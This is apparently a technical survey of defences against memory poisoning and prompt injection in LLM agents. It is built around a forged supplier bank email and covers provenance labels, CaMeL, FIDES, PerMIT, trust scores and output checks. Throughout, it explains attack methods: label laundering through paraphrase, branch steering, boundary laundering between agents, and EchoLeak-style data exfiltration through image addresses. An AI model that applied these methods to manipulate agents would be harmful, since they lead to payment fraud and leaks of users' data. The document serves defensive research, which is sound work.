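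Louck also found that 67% of attacks succeeded against the two-source requirement when an attacker controlled two independent trusted sources. Requiring three sources stopped them again. When the two sources shared an upstream data supplier, simply counting sources was just as vulnerable, but a monitor that accounted for the shared supplier counted them as one.

The machine-checked proof covers a small model of such a system, with three places for entries, at most two sessions and a threshold of two sources. A program checked every state the model can reach. Under a rule based on content or lineage, it found that an untrusted write followed by a paraphrase and an action breaks the security condition. Under origin-bound authority, none of the 3,270 reachable states broke it. The program also confirmed that no single step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. Louck argues by hand that this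 holds for any number of entries and sessions.

The guarantee assumes that the origin labels are correct, that the cryptography holds and that the attacker can't imitate the user's authorisation. The first assumption matters most. If the company had listed the printer's mailbox as a trusted channel, an email from someone who had hijacked it would be labelled trusted, and the payment could go through without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the agent's actions, so the agent can still tell the owner that the printer has changed banks, and the owner may then make the payment by hand.

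The third premise is disputable for lineage defences. An attacker can erase an entry's ancestry by paraphrasing if the system infers ancestry from the text, but not if a program records everything that was in the context window when the agent wrote the entry. Louck accepts that a lineage system whose labels can't rise would be a form of the same design. The remaining problem is how to record an entry's sources without marking the whole store as untrusted.

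### Coarse and weighted records of ancestry

Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, stores the parents of each entry, meaning the earlier items in the context window when the agent wrote it. Each parent *p* of an entry *c* has a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the entry. The system numbers its trust levels from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number means a greater risk, and computes

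risk(c) = max{risk(p) : w(p, c) > τ}

where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. Coarse marking gives every parent a weight of 1. Weighted attribution asks a second language model to estimate each parent's influence, so that a harmless note doesn't become untrusted merely because an email was in view at the time.

The external label can disappear as the weights shrink over several rewrites, and a higher threshold gives less protection because the label disappears sooner. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose estimate starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% at each step, which gives 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. The printer's account number went through three rewrites between the email and the summary "We pay the printer monthly into account 20417786". With a threshold of 0.3, the label would reach that summary, but with a threshold of 0.5, it would disappear at the third rewrite. The system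 would then trust the summary, because it treats an entry with no strong parent as trusted.

With coarse marking and any threshold below 1, the label survives any number of rewrites. Ouyang and Hou used this setup for their main result, in which MemLineage stopped all three scripted attacks. Each attack was a single fixed scenario, so the result shows that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't measure how often it would stop attacks in general. They also scripted the judge's weights, and a real judge could lose labels faster or slower.

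An attacker can exploit the default of "trusted" in two ways. The agent may save an entry without recording its parents, or the attacker may keep the planted text's weight below the threshold. In the simulation, the second method worked with a weight of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.3. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions that depend on an entry with no recorded parent, but it also blocked a reminder the user had written directly.

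Coarse marking can leave an agent almost unable to work, as happened in Zhan and colleagues' experiment when every memory was given the least trusted label. MemLineage reduces this problem by checking each argument of a tool call separately. Ouyang and Hou tested 13 actions with both trusted and untrusted content in the context window. A rule that refused actions with such mixed content blocked all 13. Checking each argument separately blocked all 13 of the attacker's values and still completed nine of the actions.

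It completed some of them by "repair", which replaces an untrusted value with a trusted one for the same argument. For the April payment, this would mean replacing the new account number with the one on file. That prevents the fraud if the email is forged. But if the printer really has moved, the trusted value is out of date and the money goes to a closed account.

### Authority for each claim

The merged supplier entry from the earlier example contains payment terms as well as the account number. If the owner set the terms and the number came from an email, one label for the whole entry will be wrong about one of them. The firewall in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* therefore limits the authority of each claim *q*:

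authority(q) ≤ min{authority(o) : o is an observation that supports q}

A claim here is the part of an entry that supplies an argument of a tool call, such as the account to pay. The levels rise from unknown through external, trusted tool, user history and user-confirmed to system. Before a tool call, the firewall finds the entries behind each argument and compares their level with the risk of the action. Reading requires only the external level, while a payment, a change of credentials or any other action with an outside effect requires a claim that the user has confirmed. If several entries could have supplied an argument, the least trusted one counts, so a confirmed entry about another supplier can't raise the level of the printer's new number.

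In the tests, no unauthorised high-risk action got through, again because the rule forbids such actions when the labels are correct. The tests with damaged labels are more useful. The firewall treats missing information as unknown, the opposite of MemLineage's default. With 20% of the source records missing, it still let no attack through, but only 81% of legitimate confirmed actions succeeded. Wrong labels were more dangerous than missing ones. When 10% of the confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when 10% of the risk levels were set too low, 11.2% succeeded.

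Writing the source into the memory text wasn't enough by itself. Without the check on tool calls, 97% of attacks succeeded when one small model wrote the memories, and all of them succeeded when another did. Zhan and colleagues' labels did much better, but each label came with rules on what it permits.

The firewall treats a single confirmation from the user as enough authority for a payment. Louck would also accept two independent sources. If the user glances at the forged email and clicks "confirm", the firewall will allow the payment to the fraudster. Its threat model excludes attackers who trick a user into giving a real confirmation.

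### Confirming an exact value

A system that relies heavily on user confirmation has to define exactly what the user has confirmed. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ties each confirmation to an exact value and one named tool. Its system trusts only what the user has typed and what someone has accepted at its gate. The planning model can't read any other stored content and handles it through placeholders.

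When the agent proposes to pay the printer into the account from the March email, the gate shows the owner the exact account number, its source and the user's original request. If the owner accepts, the system creates a new, confirmed copy of the number for use with the payment tool, and the original entry stays untrusted. The owner must confirm separately if the number differs by even one digit or is used with a different tool.

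Jiang and colleagues proved that every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is one the user either typed or confirmed for that tool. A proof checker verified this for single-user runs of any length, which goes further than Louck's small model. The proof assumes that a user who accepts a displayed value intends it, and doesn't show that the value is true.

The tests used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants an instruction in memory to make the agent leak data in a later session. With an ordinary document index and no defence, between 0% and 80% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With PerMIT and a language model deciding at the gate, none succeeded. Even with a gate that accepted everything, the success rate was 10% or less, so most of the protection came from keeping the stored text away from the planning model. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of the confirmations,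 and nobody has searched for texts that would fool the verifying models.

A confirmation in PerMIT is also tied only to a value and a tool, not to the purpose, the date or the other arguments of the call. Once the owner has confirmed the printer's account for payments, the agent could pay the electricity bill into it without asking again, and the confirmation would remain valid even after the account was closed. Louck's single-use token avoids both problems, but the company would have to authorise every payment that depends on an untrusted value.

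### Endorsements from a community

PerMIT can also share confirmations between users. Each acceptance counts as one endorsement of an entry, with at most one per identity. After *N* endorsements, other users can rely on the entry without checking it. Suppose an attacker controls *f* identities and an honest reviewer catches a bad entry with probability *q*. The chance that the entry collects enough endorsements without an objection is then at most

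(1 − q)^(N − f)

The full bound also includes the chance that a bad entry survives an objection and the resulting panel vote. Jiang and colleagues calculate a total of 0.9% per attempt for their example settings.

The result depends heavily on *q*. If ten endorsements are required and three come from false identities, seven genuine reviewers who each catch 80% of bad entries would all miss one about once in 78,000 attempts. For the forged bank email, *q* could be very low. If reviewers have only the email to go on and reject 1% of such notices, the bound rises to 93%. Adding reviewers helps if they can test an entry for themselves, but much less if they all read the same email. Jiang and colleagues find in simulations that correlated mistakes raise the risk, and recommend a mix of models and users.

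Communities of up to 90 agents also built shared notes on telecom support. None of 12 planted texts gained community approval. The notes improved the performance of two of the three models on new telecom tasks but made no measurable difference in banking, where agents could already look up what they needed. In the largest telecom communities, unfiltered notes gave higher average scores than approved ones for all three models, so the reason to require approval is security.

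### Trust scores

Scoring systems use origin as one consideration among several. In Aegis, the memory layer that Karunanidhi tested with false statements, an entry's rank in a search depends mainly on

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

plus smaller terms for age and past usefulness. The default weights were 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust. Content from the user's own conversations had a trust value of 0.7, and untrusted content had 0. An untrusted entry will outrank a trusted one if its advantage in similarity exceeds

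0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175

The planted statements reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, and the trust term was too weak to offset this. The system answered 31.7% of the questions correctly with the trust term and 30.0% without it, a difference well within chance.

Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 increased the margin to 0.544. Planted statements then ranked first for 2% of questions, down from 87%, and accuracy rose to 47.5%. In a second test, Karunanidhi also marked about a fifth of the harmless conversation as untrusted, and the new weights raised accuracy from 32% to 70%. Some of that gain came from removing irrelevant material, since no answer needed the harmless content marked as untrusted.

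A third test contained no planted statements, but the passages with the answers were untrusted. Accuracy fell from 86% to 4%, though the agent said it didn't know in 96% of its answers. None of the needed passages appeared in the search results for any of the 120 questions. The margin excluded them, because an untrusted entry needs a similarity to the question above 1.04 to outrank a trusted entry at 0.5, and similarity can't exceed 1.

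Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work for this kind of score, because any weight large enough to resist an attacker who imitates the question also excludes useful untrusted content. This conclusion is based on similarities measured in one system with one embedding model, and another model might spread them more widely. Karunanidhi suggests a quota for untrusted content in the search results, but hasn't tested one.

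A heavy trust weight would hide the printer's email from the bookkeeping agent, which would go on paying the old account without any sign of a change. Under a rule about authority, the agent can still find the email, report it and ask the owner to check. A quota would let the agent see some untrusted content but wouldn't limit what the agent does with it.

Karunanidhi also describes a defence by Sunil and colleagues for agents that work with clinical records, which combines a moderation check with retrieval that ranks entries by trust and age. They tested it on planted text that contained instructions. Karunanidhi argues that plain false statements would pass the moderation check, as they passed Aegis's screening, and that only the ranking could then stop them. Louck's objection also applies, because a planted claim can gain trust when the agent restates it. If the system ranks recent entries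 higher, it will also place a forged bank account number above the genuine one it replaces.

### Agreement between related entries

A-MemGuard relies on agreement between memories instead of trust values. It compares the reasoning that related memories lead to, and treats a memory as suspect if its reasoning departs from the consensus. In Jiang and colleagues' tests with a document index, it lowered the attack success rate on Kimi K2.5 only from 80% to 70%. On GLM-5 and GPT-5.4, the rate was five percentage points higher than with no defence, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

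An attacker can also manufacture agreement, as Louck points out, and the deceived company's agent adds to it with every payment it records. A genuine change of bank at first fails the same test, because the printer's new account number contradicts every earlier payment on record.

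## Separating untrusted content from decisions

The company can't tell from the email alone who owns the new account, but it can limit what an unverified email can change. A trust boundary is a limit on what untrusted content can influence. For the bookkeeping agent, a sensible boundary would let the printer's email affect what it tells the owner, but not where the agent sends money.

The company can prompt or train the model to keep this boundary, or enforce it with a program outside the model. A model may not follow its prompt, whereas the program applies its rule whatever the model outputs. The rule can still be wrong or incomplete.

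### Asking the model to respect the boundary

Spotlighting and the instruction hierarchy both date from spring 2024. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text to make its origin more obvious to the model (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). The labels that Pulipaka and colleagues put around documents are a simple version of this. The instruction hierarchy is a training method that teaches the model to put the operator's instructions above the user's, and both above any instructions in a tool result. If an email tells the agent to forward the customer list, a model trained this way should treat that sentence as part of the email and carry on with its task.

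Both methods depend on what the model has learned, so neither gives a guarantee. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues that succeeded 100% of the time against the instruction hierarchy combined with a similar training method. The hierarchy also can't help against the forged bank email, because that email contains no instructions.

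Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 fixed attack cases on each of five models, in a version of AgentDojo where several agents share the work. With no outside defence, the attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5. The rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was 2.1%, but that model completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacks rather than resistant to them. The researchers also warn against reading too much into GPT-5.5's zero, since a large public contest with adaptive attackers found successful attacks on every frontier model it covered.

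### Planning before reading: CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, enforces the boundary outside the model. It builds on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't seen any external content.
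2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It keeps their results in variables, and the privileged model doesn't see what is in them.
3. When the plan needs a detail from a text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or an account number.
4. The interpreter attaches "capabilities" to each value, which record where the value came from and who may read it.
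5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their capabilities, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose the owner asks the agent to pay the printer's April invoice into the account given in the printer's latest email. A simplified plan might look like this:

```
invoice = find_invoice("printer", "April")
email   = latest_email("printer")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Which account number is given?", email)
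send_money(account, invoice.amount)
```

If the email also contains a hidden instruction to send a stranger the customer list, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can only return an odd value for the account. The program has no line that sends a customer list, and the email can't add one. The forged bank email works without adding a line, because the quarantined model correctly reads out the fraudster's account number and the program's last line pays the money into that account.

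A policy can forbid this. One example from Nikolaou and colleagues bars any payment whose recipient or amount is tainted, meaning derived from an untrusted source. The interpreter would refuse the payment because the account number came from an email. It would also refuse a payment based on a genuine email. If the printer had sent the invoice, the amount would be tainted too. The agent could pay using only account numbers and amounts that the owner had typed or that came from a source the company trusts, such as its own order records.

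Untrusted content can select among the steps already in a plan without adding any. If the plan pays the old account unless the email announces a new one, the email determines which account gets paid. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports an extreme case from a rerun of CaMeL with its policies switched off. When asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose any action without changing the plan.

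CaMeL also trusts everything in the user's request. If the owner pastes the printer's email into the request, the privileged model reads it directly. PerMIT, by Jiang and colleagues, avoids this by labelling pasted text as untrusted.

An agent that plans before it reads can't respond to results that its plan didn't anticipate. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, even with no policies. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the plan had to be final before the agent saw any results, and some tasks needed a step that the plan lacked. Planning ahead is harder still for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans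 for such tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the whole plan before it runs. A company could require, for example, a confirmation step before any payment to a new account. If a plan could reach the payment without that step, the checker would send the faulty path back to the privileged model for a new plan before any tool ran. The checker has no information about how often a loop will repeat, so it allows for every possibility and sometimes rejects a safe plan.

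### Labels and policy checks: FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the planning model decide each step as it goes but restricts what the model can do after seeing untrusted content. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The confidentiality label can be a list of the people allowed to read the data.

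As in Louck's design, data derived from several sources is only as trusted as the least trusted of them. Costa and colleagues write the combination of two labels as ⊔ and apply it to lists of readers too:

T ⊔ U = U

{Ana, Ben, Carl} ⊔ {Ben, Carl, Dina} = {Ben, Carl}

Only people allowed to read both sources may therefore read a summary of them.

The model's context has a label too, and everything the model produces inherits it. If the printer's email entered the context, every later tool call would count as untrusted. FIDES prevents this by putting any result with a stricter label than the context into a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also read the variable's contents, but then the context becomes untrusted.

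Before each tool call, a program compares the labels with a policy. The basic policy for a consequential action allows the call only if

label(choice of tool) ⊔ label(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(argument *n*) = T

A second policy allows a tool call to send data out only if every recipient is on that data's list of readers.

To pay the printer, the agent fetches the email, and FIDES hides the body in a variable. A quarantined model extracts the account number into a second variable, which the planning model passes to the payment tool. The choice of tool is trusted because it follows from the owner's request, but the account number is untrusted. Combining trusted and untrusted labels gives an untrusted label (T ⊔ U = U), so the policy refuses the payment. A policy that checked only the choice of tool would allow the payment to the fraudster.

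Costa and colleagues suggest that a looser policy for a messaging tool could require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the message, so that the agent can send someone a summary of a web page. For payments, the company would have to list the account number among the arguments that must be trusted.

### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They compared it with a basic agent that puts every result in its context and with one that hides every tool result and never opens it. The table gives the number of successful attacks over all four kinds of work and the share of banking tasks completed without an attack, in per cent:

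| Agent | Successful attacks, no policy | Successful attacks, with policy | Banking tasks completed, no policy | Banking tasks completed, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 | 98.8 | 37.5 |
| Hides all results | 0 | 0 | 57.4 | 56.3 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 65.0 | 52.5 |

The zeros are weak evidence about forged account numbers because the policies in this test didn't check tool arguments. The researchers also didn't count attacks that altered text without changing the agent's steps or leaking data.

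With policies on, the basic agent failed most banking tasks because many of them involve following instructions in a file, and reading the file made the context untrusted. FIDES did better on banking, though slightly worse than the agent that hid everything. Across all four kinds of work, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent under the same policies, and 16 points more with the stronger model o1.

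Some of the remaining failures occur because the planning model isn't given the rules. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the model each tool's policy and the labels on its own context. The model can then avoid opening an email before a payment unless the task requires it. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without requiring a person's approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

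Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with the newer GPT-5.2. It completed 66.7% of them without policies and 37.5% with policies, although these figures come from only 16 tasks, each run three times. They also sorted the 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack requires a tool call or file that a plan for the user's task would never include, so settling the plan in advance normally stops it. In the other 47, the attacker could exploit steps already in the plan. The forged bank email is this kind of attack, because the owner's plan already includes a payment.

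### Non-interference and its exceptions

Non-interference is a strict standard for a trust boundary. It requires that changing only the untrusted inputs never changes a trusted output. For a program *f* that always gives the same output for the same input, this means:

if *x* and *y* have the same trusted parts, then *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) have the same trusted parts

A language model's output varies at random, so Garby and colleagues compare the probabilities of different outputs. Their version of the standard also allows differences in whether the program finishes. They designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved that every program in it without an explicit exception meets this standard. A proof checker verified the result.

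If two copies of the printer's email differ only in the account number, and the payment is a trusted output, non-interference requires the same payment in both cases. An agent that meets this standard can therefore never pay into an account it learned about from an email, even a genuine one. Garby and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. The agent can't do this task unless the untrusted page influences the payment.

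The standard is just as demanding for secrets. Costa and colleagues estimate that enforcing it would largely mean banning any tool that writes public data once the agent has used a tool that may read secret data. FIDES instead blocks only direct copies of a secret, so an observer might still infer something about the secret from the sequence of tool calls.

Useful agents therefore need exceptions, usually in the form of endorsement, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. A developer can limit the risk by endorsing only values from a short list. An answer chosen from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. The bookkeeping agent could endorse a yes-or-no answer about whether an email announces a change of bank, and use it to alert the owner. An eight-digit account number has a hundred million possible values, or about 27 bits,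 which is enough for a fraudster to specify an account. Even a yes-or-no answer can lead to a financial loss if the plan makes a payment depend on it.

Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, lets the planning model write endorsements into its program. The model tests the program on artificial data and finalises it before it runs on real data, so an attacker can't influence which values it endorses. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks. With two other models, removing endorsements reduced the share of completed tasks from 75% to 62.5% for one and from 64.6% to 54.2% for the other.

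Only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, both in the same case. The user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a forged request. This closely resembles the forged bank email. Banning endorsement blocks the attack, but it also blocks the payment when the file is genuine. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and excluded it from their threat model. They see it as a general limit of information-flow control, because recognising the forgery would depend on what the file means, and the labels only record where it came from.

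### Intent-to-execution integrity

The standards so far concern the path from outside data to a tool call. In May 2026, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, proposed a broader one that runs from the user's intent to what the tools do. They compare an agent to a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into instructions for a machine. A compiler is correct if the machine does what the code prescribes, and an agent is secure, in their sense, if its actions match what the user intended. They divide this into four properties:

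| Property | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action goes back to an instruction from an authenticated user | The agent obeys a line in an email it was summarising |
| Data flow integrity | Values in tool calls respect rules on where data may come from and go | A report to a colleague includes passwords from a settings file |
| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant content doesn't change the agent's decisions | A paper's praise of itself raises its review score |
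| Tool integrity | Tools do only what they declare | An image tool secretly copies the user's login keys |

For judgment integrity, let *J*(*q*, *d*) be the agent's decision on request *q* after reading data *d*. If δ is an addition to the data that doesn't change the right answer, the decision must stay the same:

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties together are sufficient, because at every step an agent either reasons about data, builds a tool call or runs a tool, and each way of corrupting these steps violates one of the properties. None of the 11 defences they reviewed fully covers all four. They credit CaMeL with full instruction and data flow integrity, but with no judgment or tool integrity. An attacker can bias an agent's review without triggering a forbidden tool call, and CaMeL relies on its tools being trustworthy. That is risky for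 agents like OpenClaw, whose users install add-ons written by strangers. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public registry to steal passwords and cryptocurrency.

CaMeL's full mark for data flow seems too high, because Garby and colleagues found gaps in how it tracks labels. Suppose a plan sets "approved" to yes, then changes it to no if the printer's email fails some check. If the email passes, the second step never runs, so CaMeL leaves "approved" labelled as trusted even though the email determined its value.

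The forged bank email can also satisfy most of the four properties. The owner asked for the payment, so the action traces back to a user's instruction. The account number is relevant to the task, so the agent can use it without violating judgment integrity. The payment tool works as declared. Only a data flow rule against taking account numbers from emails would stop the payment, and the company has to write that rule itself.

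### Labels that don't travel with the data

Data flow integrity, as Qu and colleagues define it, requires labels to persist across sessions. Peters-Gill and colleagues show how labels can disappear even within a single task. They had three agents share a job, each protected by CaMeL without policies. A main agent got a list of job applicants from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a colleague a summary, which it included in the text of the request. The summary contained an instruction that the researchers had planted in the database. Because CaMeL treats a request as trusted, the notification agent's privileged model read the instruction and planned an extra email to an outside address.

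The researchers call this boundary laundering. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. Boundary laundering was rare, but it accounted for every attack that still succeeded with CaMeL. When the researchers also made the agents pass data separately from instructions, with the data's labels attached, no attack succeeded. This further change lowered the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by an average of only 3.2 percentage points.

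A context store can likewise make untrusted data look trusted when it carries the data from one session of an agent to another. In March, CaMeL or FIDES would correctly treat the number in the printer's email as untrusted. If the agent saves only the text, without the untrusted label, the system has to assign a new label in April.

If stored text counts as trusted by default, the fraudster's account number passes a policy that would have stopped it in March. An instruction planted in March could also add an action to the April plan if CaMeL's privileged model received stored memory in its system prompt, as the model in Hermes does. If stored text instead counts as untrusted by default, the policy refuses payments to every stored account, including those the owner typed in.

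FIDES can still protect an agent that reads stored data later, provided the store keeps the data's labels. Under its rules, a tool that saves data passes the label to the store, and a tool that later reads the data retrieves the label with it. Ouyang and Hou suggest running FIDES on top of their MemLineage store, which attaches the label to each entry.

Other systems save labels in different places. The tracker in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) saves its labels to disk at the end of a session and restores them with the agent's notes. In one test case, an agent stores a confidential sales forecast and uses it in a report three days later. Ouyang and Hou object that nothing protects these labels cryptographically, so an attacker who could write to the store could also change them. *Flowsh* (2026), a command line for agents, keeps each label in the file system's record of the file, so the label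 is the same whichever path the agent uses to reach the file. Programs on the user's computer that run outside the agent's sandbox can still change the labels, and the design assumes they won't.

Saved labels can also be wrong from the start. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each memory item by the passages that support it, instead of giving a whole session one label. An attacker can write text that blurs which passage an item came from, so the item may get a more trusted label than it should. *AgentKernel* accepts this risk and relies on a separate limit, outside the model, on what the agent's tools can do.

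## Checking an output before it takes effect

No money moves until the program around the model runs the payment call, even if the store has mislabelled the fraudster's account number as trusted. The program can examine the finished call before running it, however the number got into it.

### Five tests of a payment call

A stored entry is valid if it is true and current. An output must meet more conditions because another program will act on it. It is valid if it has the correct form, is safe for the receiving program, is supported by evidence, is authorized by the user and fits the current state of the world. The table applies these tests to the April payment into the fraudster's account.

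| Test | Question | Usual mechanism | Forged payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Does the call have the right fields and kinds of value? | Schema, check digits | Passes |
| Safety for the receiver | Could the receiving program run part of the output as a command, or leak data by displaying it? | Escaping, link restrictions | Passes |
| Evidence | Does each value appear in the source the agent took it from? | Matching against the document | Passes, because the source is the forged email |
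| Authority | Has the user or the company permitted this action with these values? | Rules on tool arguments | Fails, if a rule covers the account number |
| Current state | Do the facts behind the action still hold? | Reading them again just before acting | Passes, because the invoice is still unpaid |

Only the authority test stops the payment. The company could also verify the number with a source the fraudster doesn't control, for example by phoning the printer.

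An output can fail any one of these tests and pass the rest. For example, the agent may leave a digit out of a payment that the owner authorised, or it may write a payment correctly but repeat one that the owner made yesterday.

### Schemas and constrained decoding

A schema lists the fields of a tool call, the type of value each field takes and any limits on that value. For a payment, it might require a supplier, an eight-digit account number and a positive amount. A program can reject a call that doesn't fit the schema, or it can prevent the model from writing one. In constrained decoding, the software removes the tokens the schema doesn't allow from the model's choices before the model writes each token. In the account field, the model can write only digits, and after the eighth digit it has to close the field.

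Many account numbers must also pass an arithmetic check that catches most typing errors, but the fraudster's number passes it too because the account is real.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares ordinary output with output constrained to a schema, using four families of models. It uses the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model calls the expected function with the expected arguments. Constrained decoding made more calls well-formed but didn't make more of them correct. The Llama and Mistral models already wrote well-formed calls, and the schema made no difference to their correctness.

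*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) also scores form and content separately, and finds that content errors remain after form errors are gone. Its content score for tool calls gives half the marks for choosing the right function and half for including the required parameters, so a payment to the wrong account could get full marks.

A strict schema may cause mistakes in small models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out that a small model may need to write out intermediate steps, but a schema made for software leaves little room for them. A wrong answer in a valid form is worrying because the next program will accept it.

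Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* treats constrained decoding as the first of several layers. It recommends a second schema check just before the tool runs, to cover what constrained decoding can't, such as how two fields relate or whether a value agrees with an outside system.

### Output that leaks data when displayed

A receiving program may run part of an output as a command. If a supplier's name contains a quotation mark and a program pastes the name unchanged into a database query, the mark may end the name too early, and the database will then try to run the rest. Escaping rewrites such characters so that the receiver treats them as ordinary text. Each kind of receiver needs its own escaping rules, because a character that is ordinary text in a database query may have a special meaning on a web page.

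A chat window is a receiving program too. To show an image, it sends a request to the image's web address, and whoever runs that site can read the full address in its logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker may get a model to put private data into such an address. The request then leaks the data, even if the user never clicks anything.

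The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sends an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot about internal matters, Copilot retrieves the email along with the company's files. Its answer then includes an image address that contains confidential data, and the employee's software requests the image automatically.

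Three defences failed in turn. Microsoft's classifier didn't flag the email as an attack, and a filter on Copilot's answers didn't remove the link. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that forwarded the request to the outsider's server.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the researchers published it, and reported no known attacks on customers. The researchers demonstrated the flaw on a widely used product, but nobody has shown that it caused a loss. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

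The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent with access to a Gmail account. The request that carried the data came from the agent's servers instead of the user's browser. A company that monitors only its employees' computers might therefore have no record of the leak.

OpenAI's agents load a web address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address in public. An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. For any other address, the agent looks for an alternative or the user sees a warning. A list of approved sites is a weak safeguard, because many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses. OpenAI's rule reduces leaks of user data but doesn't eliminate them, since an agent's choice among several public addresses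 can still reveal a little information. The rule also doesn't check whether the page is truthful.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls this safeguard Safe Url and says it is meant to detect when an agent would send information from the conversation to a third party. The forged payment call wouldn't trigger it, because the call pays the wrong person but contains no web address and sends no secret.

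### Matching values to documents

An agent may misread an email or make up a number. A program can catch many such errors by searching the source for the value. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company FlowX.AI does this for data that a model extracts from business documents. The program looks for an exact match, for a near match in case the formatting differs, and for the value beside an expected label such as "Total". A number found next to the wrong label gets a lower score. The program also checks fields against one another, for example whether the items on an invoice add up to the total. If the important values score too low, the document goes to a person.

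None of these checks uses a language model, so sounding plausible doesn't help an invented amount pass. Răduță and colleagues' results come from a made-up insurer, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how well it works.

The forged email would pass a matching check perfectly because it contains the fraudster's exact number beside the right label. Matching shows that the agent copied the document correctly, but not that the document is true.

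Matching also has to use the original message. If the program searches the agent's summary for the account number, it will find the number because the agent put it there. The entry therefore needs a link to the email, but consolidation often drops that link. To find out whether the number is correct, the company needs a source that the email's author couldn't have written, such as the bank's record of who holds the account.

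### Rules on tool arguments

An authority rule states which values an action may use and who may supply them. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like the printer's invoice. A user asks an agent to pay an invoice into account B, but the invoice contains a line asking for payment into account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but only the user may choose the recipient. *PROVISO* calls an action admissible if trusted sources permit what it does and whom it affects, while its other details may come from trusted or external sources.

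A company can enforce such rules at a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and reads the arguments of each call. AWS recommends this for business rules such as a maximum payment, partly because the company can then change a rule without rewriting the tool. A maximum wouldn't stop the April fraud, because the printer's invoice is for the usual amount. The rule has to cover the account:

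```
allow the payment if
    the account is on the owner's list for this supplier
    and the amount matches an open order
    and the invoice is unpaid
otherwise refuse it
```

CaMeL and FIDES also check arguments, but they depend on labels that record where each value came from. A list of accounts still works if the store has lost those labels. The agent must not be able to edit the list, or it could add the fraudster's account itself after reading the March email.

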